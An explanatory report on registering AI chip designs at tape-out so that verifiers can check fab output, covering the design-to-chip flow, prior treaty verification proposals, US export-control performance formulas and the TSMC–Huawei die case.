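# Registering chip designs at tape-out to verify what a fab produces

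## How a design becomes a chip, and what registration would add

Design registration is a proposed way to verify what a chip factory produces. A company that designs a chip would declare the design to an outside verifier at tape-out, when it releases the finished design for manufacture. The verifier might be a national regulator, an international agency or a neutral third party. The declaration would state what the design is, who ordered it and which factory will make it. The company would also either place the design file in escrow, with a custodian who may open it only under agreed conditions, or submit a cryptographic commitment. A commitment is a short fingerprint of the file that reveals nothing useful about its contents but exposes any later change to it. Inspectors could then compare the factory's tooling and finished chips with the registered file.

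Registering chip designs is part of a wider effort to find ways for governments to check each other's compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips or AI accelerators, so many proposals for such an agreement begin by counting them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that tracking chips from the factory onwards will work better than searching for hidden data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. But a factory makes whatever pattern a customer sends it, so anyone counting AI chips as they leave needs a way to identify them. The best record for this is the design file, which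 another company wrote.

### From circuit description to layout file

Engineers designing an AI accelerator first describe its circuit as text in a hardware description language. This register-transfer level (RTL) description specifies which storage elements hold which values and what happens to those values on each clock cycle. Anyone who can read the RTL can see fairly directly what the chip is for, because it shows how many multiplication units the chip has, how wide they are, and how they connect to memory.

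Software then turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires that join them. Another program confirms that the netlist performs the same function as the RTL, according to *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on locking chip designs against theft and tampering. Next, place-and-route tools give every gate a position and every wire a path. This produces the layout file, usually in the GDSII or OASIS format, which describes the shapes on every layer of the chip. *Fab Forensics*, by Bloom, Narahari and Simha, calls it "essentially a large database of polygons".

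Those polygons are enough to build the chip, but it is hard to tell from them what the chip does, because most of the names, comments and structure that helped a human reader are gone by this point. Recovering the gates from the shapes takes reverse engineering. The design company holds the RTL, the netlist and the layout, while the foundry (the company that manufactures chips for others, in a factory called a fab) normally receives only the layout.

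Modern chips also contain IP blocks, ready-made pieces of circuit that the designer licenses from other companies. Bloom and colleagues distinguish soft IP from hard IP. Soft IP arrives as source code or already synthesised logic, so the designer can read at least some of it. Hard IP arrives as finished layout that its vendor guarantees for one fab's process, and it is merged with the designer's own polygons. A vendor that does not want customers to see its polygons can give them an outline to design around and let the foundry insert the real layout. The file the designer sends at tape-out then lacks those polygons, and the complete layout exists only at the foundry. This complicates registration, because the designer can submit only the incomplete file.

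Before anyone can draw a layout, the foundry has to supply its process design kit, which contains the confidential rules and component models for designing on its manufacturing process. The rules set limits such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between wires, and the models predict how a transistor will behave. A layout therefore works only for the process whose kit it follows, and a company that wanted to move its accelerator to a rival foundry would keep the RTL but redo most of the physical design. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), citing the OECD, gives this dependence as one reason design capacity is hard to replace, because companies have to qualify tools, libraries, engineering skills and process specifications together. It also lets a verifier reject as false any declaration that names a factory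 unable to run the layout's process. However, anyone who opens a layout sees some of the foundry's secrets as well as the designer's.

More than one company may work on a chip's design. According to *Defense-in-Depth*, design houses short of time may hire outside firms to insert the test circuitry or to do the whole physical layout, and may receive the final GDSII file from them. The company whose name goes on the accelerator may therefore never have run the place-and-route tools. A registration rule would have to specify which company signs the declaration. It should probably be the one that places the order with the foundry, since only that company is certain to exist for every chip.

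### Masks, wafers and packages

At tape-out the layout goes to the foundry, which checks it against the process rules and then changes it. Bloom and colleagues describe fab staff adding, removing and modifying polygons, for instance widening lines that the machinery cannot print at the drawn width. On advanced processes the foundry also distorts many shapes to cancel out blurring from the optics. Software then converts the edited file into the format used by the machine that writes the masks.

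Even when everyone is honest, the foundry's edits make the file that drives the mask writer differ from the file the designer sent. A cryptographic fingerprint changes completely if one polygon moves, so the fingerprint of the registered layout (the layout file that the declaration refers to) will not match a fingerprint of the mask data. Linking the two requires some record of the foundry's edits.

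The mask set is the set of plates, one or more for each layer, that the fab uses to project the pattern onto silicon. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of them. Masks are the first physical form of the design, and they are attractive to a verifier because they are few and expensive, and each is used to make a very large number of chips. They normally stay with the foundry or the mask shop that serves it, even though the customer pays for them.

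The fab then builds the chip up layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers, which takes months. Each repeat of the pattern becomes a die, a rectangular piece of finished silicon. The foundry knows how many wafers it started, which masks it used on them and how many came out, but the designer knows only how many it ordered and how many arrived. People at the fab could therefore run more wafers than the customer ordered without the customer knowing, which hardware-security researchers call overbuilding. Bloom and colleagues treat it as a crime that would need several fab workers to collude, but in a dispute between states, the government might order it.

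After fabrication, the wafer is tested and sawn into dies, which are then packaged. In its account of guidance on hardware threats, Rambus, a company that sells chip technology, lists another step between testing and sawing, called personalisation, in which the maker writes keys or identifiers into individual chips. A packaging house (US rules call it an OSAT) may do the assembly and the final tests. For an AI accelerator, assembly usually means joining the logic die to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. A package may hold more than one logic die. A die designed to work as one part of a multi-die package is called a chiplet. The packaging house knows how many dies it received and what it joined them to, and it can do its job without seeing the layout.

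Knowledge of the accelerator is therefore divided: the designer knows what the chip does, the foundry knows how many it made, and the packaging house knows what the dies became. Registration would link what the designer knows to the foundry's count at tape-out, the one point when the two companies have to exchange a file anyway.

### Why inspecting wafers is not enough

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here because they can measure the quantity that matters to the treaty, the share of the isotope uranium-235, directly from a sample, without paperwork from the plant. That share is about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium, 3 to 5 per cent in fuel for most power reactors, and around 90 per cent in weapons material.

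The same machines make phone processors and AI accelerators from the same silicon and chemicals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that it is difficult to work out a chip's function and capabilities from its outward characteristics, but that AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. Both can be true because the difficulty depends on the stage at which the chip is inspected. HBM is added at packaging, so a wafer inside the fab has none. The matrix-multiplication circuits are already in the silicon, but finding them takes imaging and someone able to interpret the image.

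Die size gives an inspector a cruder clue. The logic die of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip, measures about 814 square millimetres, while a phone processor is closer to 100, a difference visible on a wafer without a microscope. But some server processors and network-switch chips are also very large, and a designer can divide an accelerator into smaller chiplets. An inspector who has only the wafer can therefore do little more than sort it into "suspicious" or "probably fine".

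Once a layout is registered, experts can examine the file, once for each design, to assess what the chip is for. Inspectors on the factory floor then need only check whether the pattern in front of them matches the file, which takes much less judgement than working out the chip's purpose from the pattern.

### What has been proposed

The earliest detailed proposals focus on counting chips and the machines that make them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapts methods from nuclear inspection to a hypothetical agreement under which states report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their advanced AI chips and chip-making machines. A fab might declare its machines truthfully but under-report what they produce. Baker suggests detecting this by putting instruments on the machines or their power systems, checking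 the fab's purchases for undeclared materials, and monitoring its perimeter for undeclared shipments. Baker's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can verify production without interrupting it, and Baker warns that the cost could otherwise be much higher.

Inspectors in Baker's sketch would examine a random sample of chips for tampering. The number they need each year is

F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

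where p is the desired probability of catching a violation, M the number of chips a serious violation would require, N the total number of chips, and F how many times a year the exercise has to happen. Suppose a violation takes 10,000 chips out of 600,000, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one bad chip in a yearly round. They need to examine 137. If the stock grows to 2.5 billion chips and the violation stays the same size, they need about 580,000. Sampling is cheap as long as cheating takes up a fair share of the total, and the formula assumes that an inspector who picks up a bad chip will recognise it as bad.

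That recognition requires something to compare the chip with. The reporting duties in Baker's sketch cover chips and machines but not the design file. ("Design information verification", a term Baker takes from nuclear safeguards, concerns the layout of buildings.) The sketch contributes to design registration a partial declaration, in the technical specifications, and a fairly full set of methods for checking quantities.

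Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would send inspectors into fabs to establish how many chips they make and what kind. The inspectors would set an upper limit on the quantity from the plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines, which project the masks. The paper notes that the type of lithography machine reveals what kind of chip a fab can make, but a fab that can make an accelerator can also make a phone processor, so the machine type doesn't show which one it is making. Inspectors could also take sample chips, perhaps partway through production, but they would check them for features that an agreement requires, not against a registered layout.

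Many proposals in this literature would put the checking inside the chip, with circuits that count computation or that stop working without a licence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and found that the ones treaty verification most needs, including on-chip metering, are the least mature. Ansari relies on an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips carry the mechanism. Design registration would use files, masks and production records that already exist. It would also help the in-chip approach, since a mandatory counter is of little use unless somebody can show that the silicon contains it.

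This last problem led Scher and Thiergart to make the proposal closest to design registration in the literature on AI agreements. They propose that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and then confirm that a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips implement the intended design. A small group of experts from each country might do the work, under strict information security to protect design secrets. They also propose a register of production facilities, chain-of-custody records for components, and inspection or continuous monitoring of fabs. Together, these measures cover much of the path from design to finished chip.

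The inspectors would see only some designs. Scher and Thiergart want assurance that nobody has planted a backdoor in a required mechanism, so their design review applies only to chips that are supposed to contain that mechanism. An accelerator that its designer calls a network processor would not be reviewed. Their register lists factories, and a listed factory can run any number of designs. Extending the review to every tape-out would close this gap, but it would also bring in a great many designs that have nothing to do with AI, which is a large part of why the scheme's treatment of secrets matters so much.

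MIRI's later draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is broader and less specific. It imagines a coalition led by the United States and China that prohibits very large training runs and keeps nearly all AI chips in monitored facilities. Article VI requires monitoring of production from the fabrication of logic chips and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, and it stops production of AI chips where monitoring is not feasible. It leaves the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to a future annex, where a register of designs would fit naturally. Monitoring HBM as well as logic chips from the start helps with counting, because only two or three companies dominate HBM and their sales can be checked against the number of accelerators that manufacturers report.

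Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also consider a simpler rule, a ban on making any new AI chips. They note that it would still require some monitoring to make sure that operating fabs produce only non-AI chips. If anything, a ban would depend more on identifying designs than the main proposal does, because fabs would produce no legitimate AI chips to track, and enforcement would rest entirely on proving that the remaining chips are what their makers say.

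Two other papers mention the idea briefly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives "only manufacturing authorized chip designs" as an example of a rule that fab inspections might verify, but does not specify a method. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests locking fab equipment to the approved design for one kind of security processor. US export rules already require foundries to check some customers' designs to determine what they may ship.

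In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) approach the problem from the perspective of hardware integrity. Their threat model runs from design through manufacturing, and they conclude that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection. They recommend layers of checks, with the most assurance for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. They also favour neutral third-party verification authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing. An authority of this kind could keep a register of designs. Tiered assurance is harder to apply to registration because the verifier has to know which chips are critical, and a disguised accelerator may not be recognised as one.

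Hardware-security research also offers a version of the fingerprint. Bloom and colleagues proposed that secure modules in a fab's workstations hash the incoming design file, log every edit and sign the result. The fab would then print the final hash on the chip so that an examiner could detect a departure from the design. The scheme relies on the fab's owner being honest and guards against rogue employees, whereas a treaty verifier has to allow for an owner who cheats on government instructions. The technique may still work against such an owner, but outsiders would have to watch the equipment.

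No published proposal appears to specify the whole scheme, in which every design is declared at tape-out, the designer submits a file or a commitment, and inspectors trace that file through the masks to the dies and the number made. The parts exist separately and were designed for somewhat different purposes.

### The four claims

For a register of designs to establish what a fab has produced, a verifier would have to be able to support four claims:

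1. Every design that the fab makes is in the register.
2. Each declaration is true.
3. The masks and the chips match the registered layout.
4. The quantities match.

Any one of the four can fail while the other three hold. A fab could run an unregistered mask set and keep accurate records of everything else it makes. A designer could register the exact layout of an accelerator and have the foundry make it faithfully in the declared number, but describe it as a video processor. A fab could register a harmless layout and then use different masks. Or every record could be accurate except the number of wafers.

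Nuclear history suggests that it is especially important for the register to be complete. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the International Atomic Energy Agency's comprehensive safeguards. But the same system, designed with declared facilities in mind, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A register that relies on designers to come forward would similarly miss any design they don't register. The remedy is presumably to start from the fab, by listing every mask set on the premises and asking for the matching register entry, even for phone processors and car chips.

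Whether a declaration is true depends on what the chip can do. The main yardstick in US export rules is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed that helps decide which chips are controlled. A designer could declare the TPP of each design, but the verifier would then want a way to confirm the number from the layout, and it is difficult to work out what a circuit does from the polygons that make it up. The verifier would also have to check that the silicon matches the file. The foundry edits the design and may merge in hard IP, so even an honestly made chip will differ from the designer's file in many small ways. The verifier needs a definition of "match" that tolerates those differences and still catches an extra bank of multipliers.

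Even a few undeclared wafers could matter. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 60 dies the size of the H100's. The draft treaty of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues allows at most 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, so one undeclared wafer could yield several times the limit if enough HBM were available. Making the 10,000 chips in Baker's example would take about 170 wafers if every die worked, or perhaps 250 with ordinary losses. At a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month, 250 is less than one per cent of a month's production. Some dies on every wafer fail, so an obvious way for a fab to hide good ones is to write them off as scrap.

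Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspection, where the aim is to make cheating detectable, and that demanding absolute tamperproofing would be a mistake. By that standard, a register of designs would be acceptable even if a determined fab might get a few wafers past the inspectors, provided that a few hundred would probably leave a trace in the masks, the wafer records or the memory sales.

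## What a designer would declare, and what the layout file can confirm

The company that places the order with the foundry would fill in the declaration, and the verifier would want to catch any false entries. The layout file helps with only some of them. Software can use the file to measure the die's area and count its transistors. The file gives at best an upper limit on clock speed, and it contains nothing about who ordered the chip or what they want it for.

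| Field | Why the verifier needs it | What the layout file adds |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner and ultimate parent | Some rules depend on who controls the designer | Nothing |
| Client behind the order, if any | A design-services company may order for somebody else | Nothing |
| Purpose | Some thresholds differ for data-centre chips | Hints only |
| Foundry and process | Inspectors need to know where to look | Confirms the process |
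| Die size | Inspectors can check it on a wafer | Exact figure |
| Arithmetic blocks and on-chip memory | Performance depends on them | A count, if software recognises the blocks |
| Memory interfaces | They limit how much HBM the chip can use | A count, with gaps where the foundry inserts licensed IP |
| Intended package | Several dies may work as one chip | Position of the contacts |
| Clock speed and performance | Classification depends on them | Upper limit |
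| Mask-set identifiers | They tie the entry to physical plates | Nothing |
| Planned volume | Inspectors compare it with wafers and memory sales | Nothing |
| Earlier versions of the design | Reviewers can concentrate on the changes | A comparison of the two files |

The ownership field has to record more than the customer named on the order, because export rules can depend on where a designer's parent company is based. In November 2026 the US government narrowed the ways in which foundries can clear chips for designers it has not vetted. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. An earlier rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, contains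 a usable model for the field. Under that rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), companies applying for the bureau's list of approved designers must describe their owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments or militaries.

The designer can't supply mask-set identifiers at tape-out because the masks don't exist yet. The foundry would have to add them later, ideally before it starts the first wafer. The designer's planned volume is only a forecast, so the foundry's figures matter too. Under the 2025 rule, foundries already report some customers' products to the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter, listing the designer, product name, model number if known, and quantity sold. A register could hold both the forecast and the quarterly figure, and a large gap between them would be a reason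 to ask questions.

Naming a design's previous version in the declaration mostly saves reviewers work. Designers often fix a fault by redrawing a few wiring layers and keeping the other masks. Software can then compare the two layouts and show a reviewer only the polygons that changed.

### What software can compute

Die area can be measured from the outline of the layout. Counting transistors takes more work but is still routine. A transistor sits wherever a shape on the gate layer crosses a shape on the layer that marks active silicon, and software can find every crossing. The total depends on counting conventions, since designers often draw one large transistor as several in parallel, and advanced processes need dummy gates that never switch. The US rule counts both active and passive transistors.

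On-chip memory is easy to spot because it consists of one small cell, usually of six transistors, repeated millions of times. HBM interfaces are also distinctive because they sit along the edge of the die and have a thousand or more data connections to each memory stack. The number of interfaces limits the number of stacks. But many designers license these interfaces as hard IP, so the file may hold only an outline. The verifier would then need the vendor or the foundry to confirm what goes there.

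Designers usually lay out one processing block and place copies of it, which the file formats can store as a single block plus a list of positions. Counting the copies is therefore simple unless the designer has flattened the file into loose polygons. Working out what the block does is harder. A Bitcoin-mining chip also consists of hundreds of identical blocks, but they compute hashes and are poorly suited to training neural networks. To tell a mining chip from one built for training, software has to recover the logic gates from the shapes and recognise multipliers among them.

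*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a closely related task as an open research problem, which is to check whether a scanned hardware layout matches its description in a hardware language. The task would be easier with a register, because the designer has the netlist and has normally compared the layout with it before tape-out. The verifier could require the netlist as well, repeat that comparison, and have the designer mark where the multipliers are. The software would then mainly need to search the rest of the layout for multipliers that the designer didn't mark.

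The Bureau of Industry and Security chose not to rely on this sort of analysis. Its 2025 rule notes that judging performance from a design file can be difficult, and that contracts may forbid foundries from analysing the file at all. The Bureau prefers to use the manufacturing process, which the foundry can verify immediately, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry and the packaging house can determine together.

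### The formulas

The formula for total processing performance is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and neural networks consist largely of these operations. The formula doubles MacTOPS because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the length of the longer input to the multiplication. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value among them, excluding speed-ups from skipping zeros in the data. A datasheet figure of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits therefore gives a TPP of 4,800, as does 600 trillion at 8 bits.

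Performance density = TPP / applicable die area

The applicable area, in square millimetres, covers every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised or stacked kind that foundries use on processes of roughly 16 nanometres and below. This measure is meant to catch modest chips that could together do the work of a large accelerator.

Aggregated approximated transistor count = sum over the advanced logic dies in the package of (transistor density × die area)

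Transistor density here means the most transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, so the formula gives a high estimate. In borderline cases, the rule lets a foundry or packaging house run standard design tools on the layout file instead.

The register should be more useful if it records TPP as a number, not just a pass or fail, because TPP can be added up across chips. The November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster describe it, sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for certain data-centre services. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each. Multiplying declared TPP by the number of chips shipped would give a verifier a running total of new computing power.

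### A worked classification

Suppose a designer registers a logic die of 300 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre-class process, for a package with no other logic die. The US rule does not list process densities, so assume that this process can fit 140 million transistors into a square millimetre. The approximated count is then

300 × 140 million = 42 billion

This is above 30 billion, the base threshold in the US rules, so the foundry would have to treat the chip as controlled unless somebody showed otherwise. Real designs don't pack transistors that tightly. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. If the registered die is similarly dense, software counting the transistors in the layout file would find about 29.4 billion, just under the threshold.

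The arithmetic gives a different answer. Say the software also finds 64 identical blocks, each with 1,024 multiply-accumulate units for 16-bit numbers. That makes 65,536 units, each completing one operation per clock cycle. At a clock speed of 1.5 gigahertz:

MacTOPS = 65,536 × 1.5 billion / 1 trillion = 98.3

TPP = 2 × 98.3 × 16 = 3,146

Performance density = 3,146 / 300 = 10.5

The stricter US category, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The hypothetical chip meets the second set of thresholds, so it falls into the category if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. An exact transistor count would have cleared the chip.

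This can happen with real chips. Groq, an American chip company, built its first accelerator on a 14-nanometre process with about 27 billion transistors and no HBM. It advertised 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 6,000. A verifier who checked only the transistor count or looked only for HBM interfaces would miss it. But the 230-megabyte block of on-chip memory that Groq used in place of HBM would be conspicuous in the layout.

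### If the designer understates the clock speed

TPP is proportional to clock speed, so the designer of the hypothetical chip could reduce its declared TPP by declaring a lower clock speed. With the same layout, the classification would change as follows.

| Declared clock (GHz) | TPP | Performance density | US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6,291 | 21.0 | 3A090.a for any market |
| 1.5 (true speed) | 3,146 | 10.5 | 3A090.a if for data centres |
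| 1.0 | 2,097 | 7.0 | 3A090.a if for data centres |
| 0.8 | 1,678 | 5.6 | 3A090.b, a less strict category, if for data centres |
| 0.75 | 1,573 | 5.2 | Neither |

Halving the declared speed takes the chip out of both categories. The US formula is vulnerable to this because it calls for the highest rate theoretically possible, but then assumes that this is the highest figure the manufacturer has published.

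A verifier with the layout could estimate the maximum clock speed somewhat better. Timing software estimates each wire's resistance and capacitance, combines them with the foundry's transistor models, and finds the slowest path that a signal must cover within one clock cycle. The delay along that path limits the clock speed, but only loosely, because better cooling permits a higher voltage, which speeds up the transistors, and because someone has to establish which paths the working chip uses. The chip's actual speed also depends on settings that the maker can write after fabrication.

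The verifier should probably classify each chip at the highest clock speed the timing analysis allows, and let the designer argue for a lower one with evidence, such as a fuse that permanently caps the clock. The controls would then cover some harmless chips. If the verifier skipped the timing analysis and assumed 3 gigahertz for every chip, the hypothetical chip's TPP would double, and the chip would be controlled even as a gaming product.

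A designer could use bit length to understate TPP in a similar way. A 16-bit integer multiplier contains roughly the circuitry of four 8-bit ones. If the designer has added the wiring to use it that way, the chip does four times as many operations at half the bit length, which doubles its TPP. A reviewer would have to examine the multiplier to find out whether it has this wiring. The layout can also lead to an overestimate, because makers switch off some blocks so they can use dies with defects. The full H100 die has 144 processor blocks, and the main data-centre version uses 132.

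### Customer and purpose

Nvidia has sold the same die, the AD102, in a gaming card and in a data-centre card. No analysis of the polygons could have determined which card a given die would go into. Yet the US category excludes chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 if they were not designed or marketed for data centres. A treaty might do better to drop this distinction and classify by capability alone, though that would mean more paperwork for makers of graphics cards.

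Field-programmable chips are even harder to check, because the customer loads the circuit after buying the chip. The layout shows how many multipliers are available but not what the customer will connect them to.

Evidence about customers and purposes has to come from company records, payments and deliveries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule includes a customer-vetting form with questions such as whether the order is too large for the customer's size and whether public records contradict its account of its business. A verifier could attach the same checks to the declaration, though they would catch a careless front company more easily than a well-funded one.

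### Who would have to register

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and relevant data centres, with an international body deciding which chips are relevant to AI. At tape-out, the verifier can't tell whether a chip is relevant until it has examined the declaration and the layout file, so the duty to register has to depend on something simpler that the foundry can see for itself.

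Requiring every design to be registered would be the easiest rule to enforce, since any mask set without an entry would be a violation. But it would also cover thousands of power regulators and sensor chips made on processes too old to produce a competitive accelerator. Google's first AI accelerator, built at 28 nanometres and in use by 2015, had 65,536 8-bit multiply-accumulate units running at 700 megahertz. Its TPP was about 730, less than a twentieth of an H100's.

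Inspectors can measure die size, but it is more useful for deciding which declarations to examine first than as a threshold. At the H100's performance density, about 82 square millimetres of silicon is enough for a TPP of 1,600, and phone processors are larger than that. A threshold low enough to catch small accelerators would also cover most phone processors, and designers could stay under a higher one by splitting a design into chiplets.

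This leaves the manufacturing process. A cut-off at 16 nanometres would cover every process suited to a modern accelerator, but also many other kinds of chips. TSMC, the largest foundry, based in Taiwan, offers versions of its 16-nanometre process for car radar and is developing one for the chips that drive phone displays. The designers of these chips would have to register, although software could quickly clear most of their files because the designs lack large arithmetic arrays.

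Some factories would also make chips on both sides of the cut-off. The plant that TSMC is building in Dresden will make planar chips at 28 and 22 nanometres and non-planar ones at 16 and 12. An inspector who found an unregistered mask set there would need to know which process it was for. At mixed sites, the older designs should therefore have a short entry too, listing the foundry, process, die size and mask identifiers but not the layout.

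### How many declarations a year

Foundries publish few figures on tape-outs, but TSMC reports that it manufactured 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, up from 11,878 products for 522 customers in 2024. Most of these products must have taped out in earlier years, so the number of new ones has to be estimated.

The list grew by 804 products in 2025. If a product stays in production for five years on average, about a fifth of the 2024 list, or 2,380 products, dropped out and were replaced. That implies about 3,180 new products in 2025. An average life of eight years would give 2,290, and four years would give 3,770. Assuming three tape-outs for every two new products, because some designs need a second attempt, the five-year estimate gives about 4,800 tape-outs at this one company.

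The only convenient figure for scaling this up to the whole world is TSMC's 40 per cent share of foundry revenue, which would imply about 12,000 tape-outs a year. This extrapolation is weak. TSMC's definition of the market includes packaging and testing firms, which make no designs of their own, and this raises the estimate. Rival foundries that concentrate on older processes probably make more designs for each dollar of revenue, which lowers it. The estimate also assumes that one "product" corresponds to one design, and it leaves out memory chips and test chips that never go on sale. The true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

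The number of declarations under a 16-nanometre cut-off depends on the share of products made at 16 nanometres and below, which has to be assumed. TSMC earned 74 per cent of its wafer revenue in 2025 from processes of 7 nanometres and below, but the share of products must be much smaller, because advanced wafers are expensive and a few customers buy enormous numbers of them. If the share is 20 per cent and other foundries add a third to TSMC's total, the verifier would receive about 1,300 declarations a year, or five each working day. A share of 10 per cent would mean about 640 a year, and 30 per cent about 1,900.

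Ownership checks would be a smaller job, because the verifier could do them once per company and then update them. TSMC makes about 24 products per customer, and its customer list grew by only 12 in a year, although some of those customers order on behalf of others.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its 2025 rule to produce 375 extra licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions, so a government office already plans for paperwork on this scale. It estimated that those 1,704 submissions would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That is enough time to complete a form, but a verifier would need far longer to establish what a layout does for each design that the software could not clear.

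## The US rules that already make foundries check customers' designs

In October 2024 TSMC learned that it had probably been making AI chips for Huawei, which US rules barred it from supplying. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, had found a die made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI accelerator at the time. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when the United States began to require a licence for chips that any foundry made for Huawei with American equipment or software, both of which every advanced foundry uses.

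TechInsights warned TSMC before publishing. TSMC stopped shipments to one customer in the middle of the month and notified the US and Taiwanese governments. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, then reported that the customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the Bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, and that a chip it had ordered matched the die in the Ascend. Nobody has published the comparison. TechInsights could tell from the silicon which foundry had made the die but not who had ordered it, so presumably somebody at TSMC checked the die against the company's files.

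Sophgo denied any involvement, saying that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and that it had sent TSMC an investigation report to prove this. If Reuters is right about the match, the denial is hard to accept, because dies don't get into another company's package by accident. But Sophgo sold its own AI processors, so an order for a large die full of multipliers need not have looked odd to TSMC.

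Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government sources had put the number of dies Huawei obtained at more than 2 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later estimated about 2.9 million. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so these estimates would mean enough for about 1 million or 1.45 million accelerators, before any losses in packaging. TSMC's production records would show the actual number, but the company has not released them.

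Within weeks, in November 2024, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers, according to Reuters. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List, its list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. No settlement appears to have followed so far.

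Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made the chip for a company based in China, given that the design was for AI. TSMC wrote in its annual report that its position in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final use of the chips it makes. TSMC could not have learned from the design that the chip was for Huawei, but a closer look at the layout might have given it a reason to refuse the order anyway, because the United States already restricted sales of powerful AI chips to anyone in China.

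### From warning signs to a presumption

Until 2025, foundries mostly relied on what customers told them about a chip's performance, with an official list of warning signs as a further check. One of these, Red Flag 19, covered any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The foundry had to question the customer about such a chip and, if the answers did not satisfy it, consult the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or apply for a licence.

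BIS introduced this red flag in October 2023 and had decided by January 2025 that it was inadequate. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the performance limits, and foundries had no guidance for checking customers' claims about them. BIS also described how a customer could get around the rules by ordering a die just below the transistor limit and having another company build it into a package that exceeds the performance limits. A foundry that ships bare wafers does not see the finished product.

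Under a rule that BIS published on 16 January 2025, a foundry or packaging house that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip falls into category 3A090.a, the stricter US category for AI chips, and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The presumption covers any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or below, or with non-planar transistors, so even a phone processor is presumed to be an AI chip until the foundry rebuts the presumption. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging houses, so a distributor who later resells the chip can classify it in the ordinary way.

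The rule reaches fabs in Taiwan and South Korea because the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with certain American technology. It applies at shipment, which may be months after tape-out.

### Three ways to rebut it

If BIS trusts a chip's designer, the foundry may rely on the designer's own datasheet, provided the TPP and performance density listed there are below the limits. The rule named 33 of these "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek, Boeing and Tesla. A committee of US agencies chose them after considering factors such as their ownership, compliance with export controls and history of buying advanced chips.

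Other companies can apply to join the list unless they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS's reason is that these excluded companies might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

BIS also created a temporary, lighter status for "authorised" designers, whose datasheets count in the same way. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, must not be located in China or have a Chinese parent, and must agree to give the foundry information for BIS. From 13 April 2026, designers were to keep the status only if they had applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to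 apply and officials more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers. A company that applies on the last day can keep the lighter status until late June 2027.

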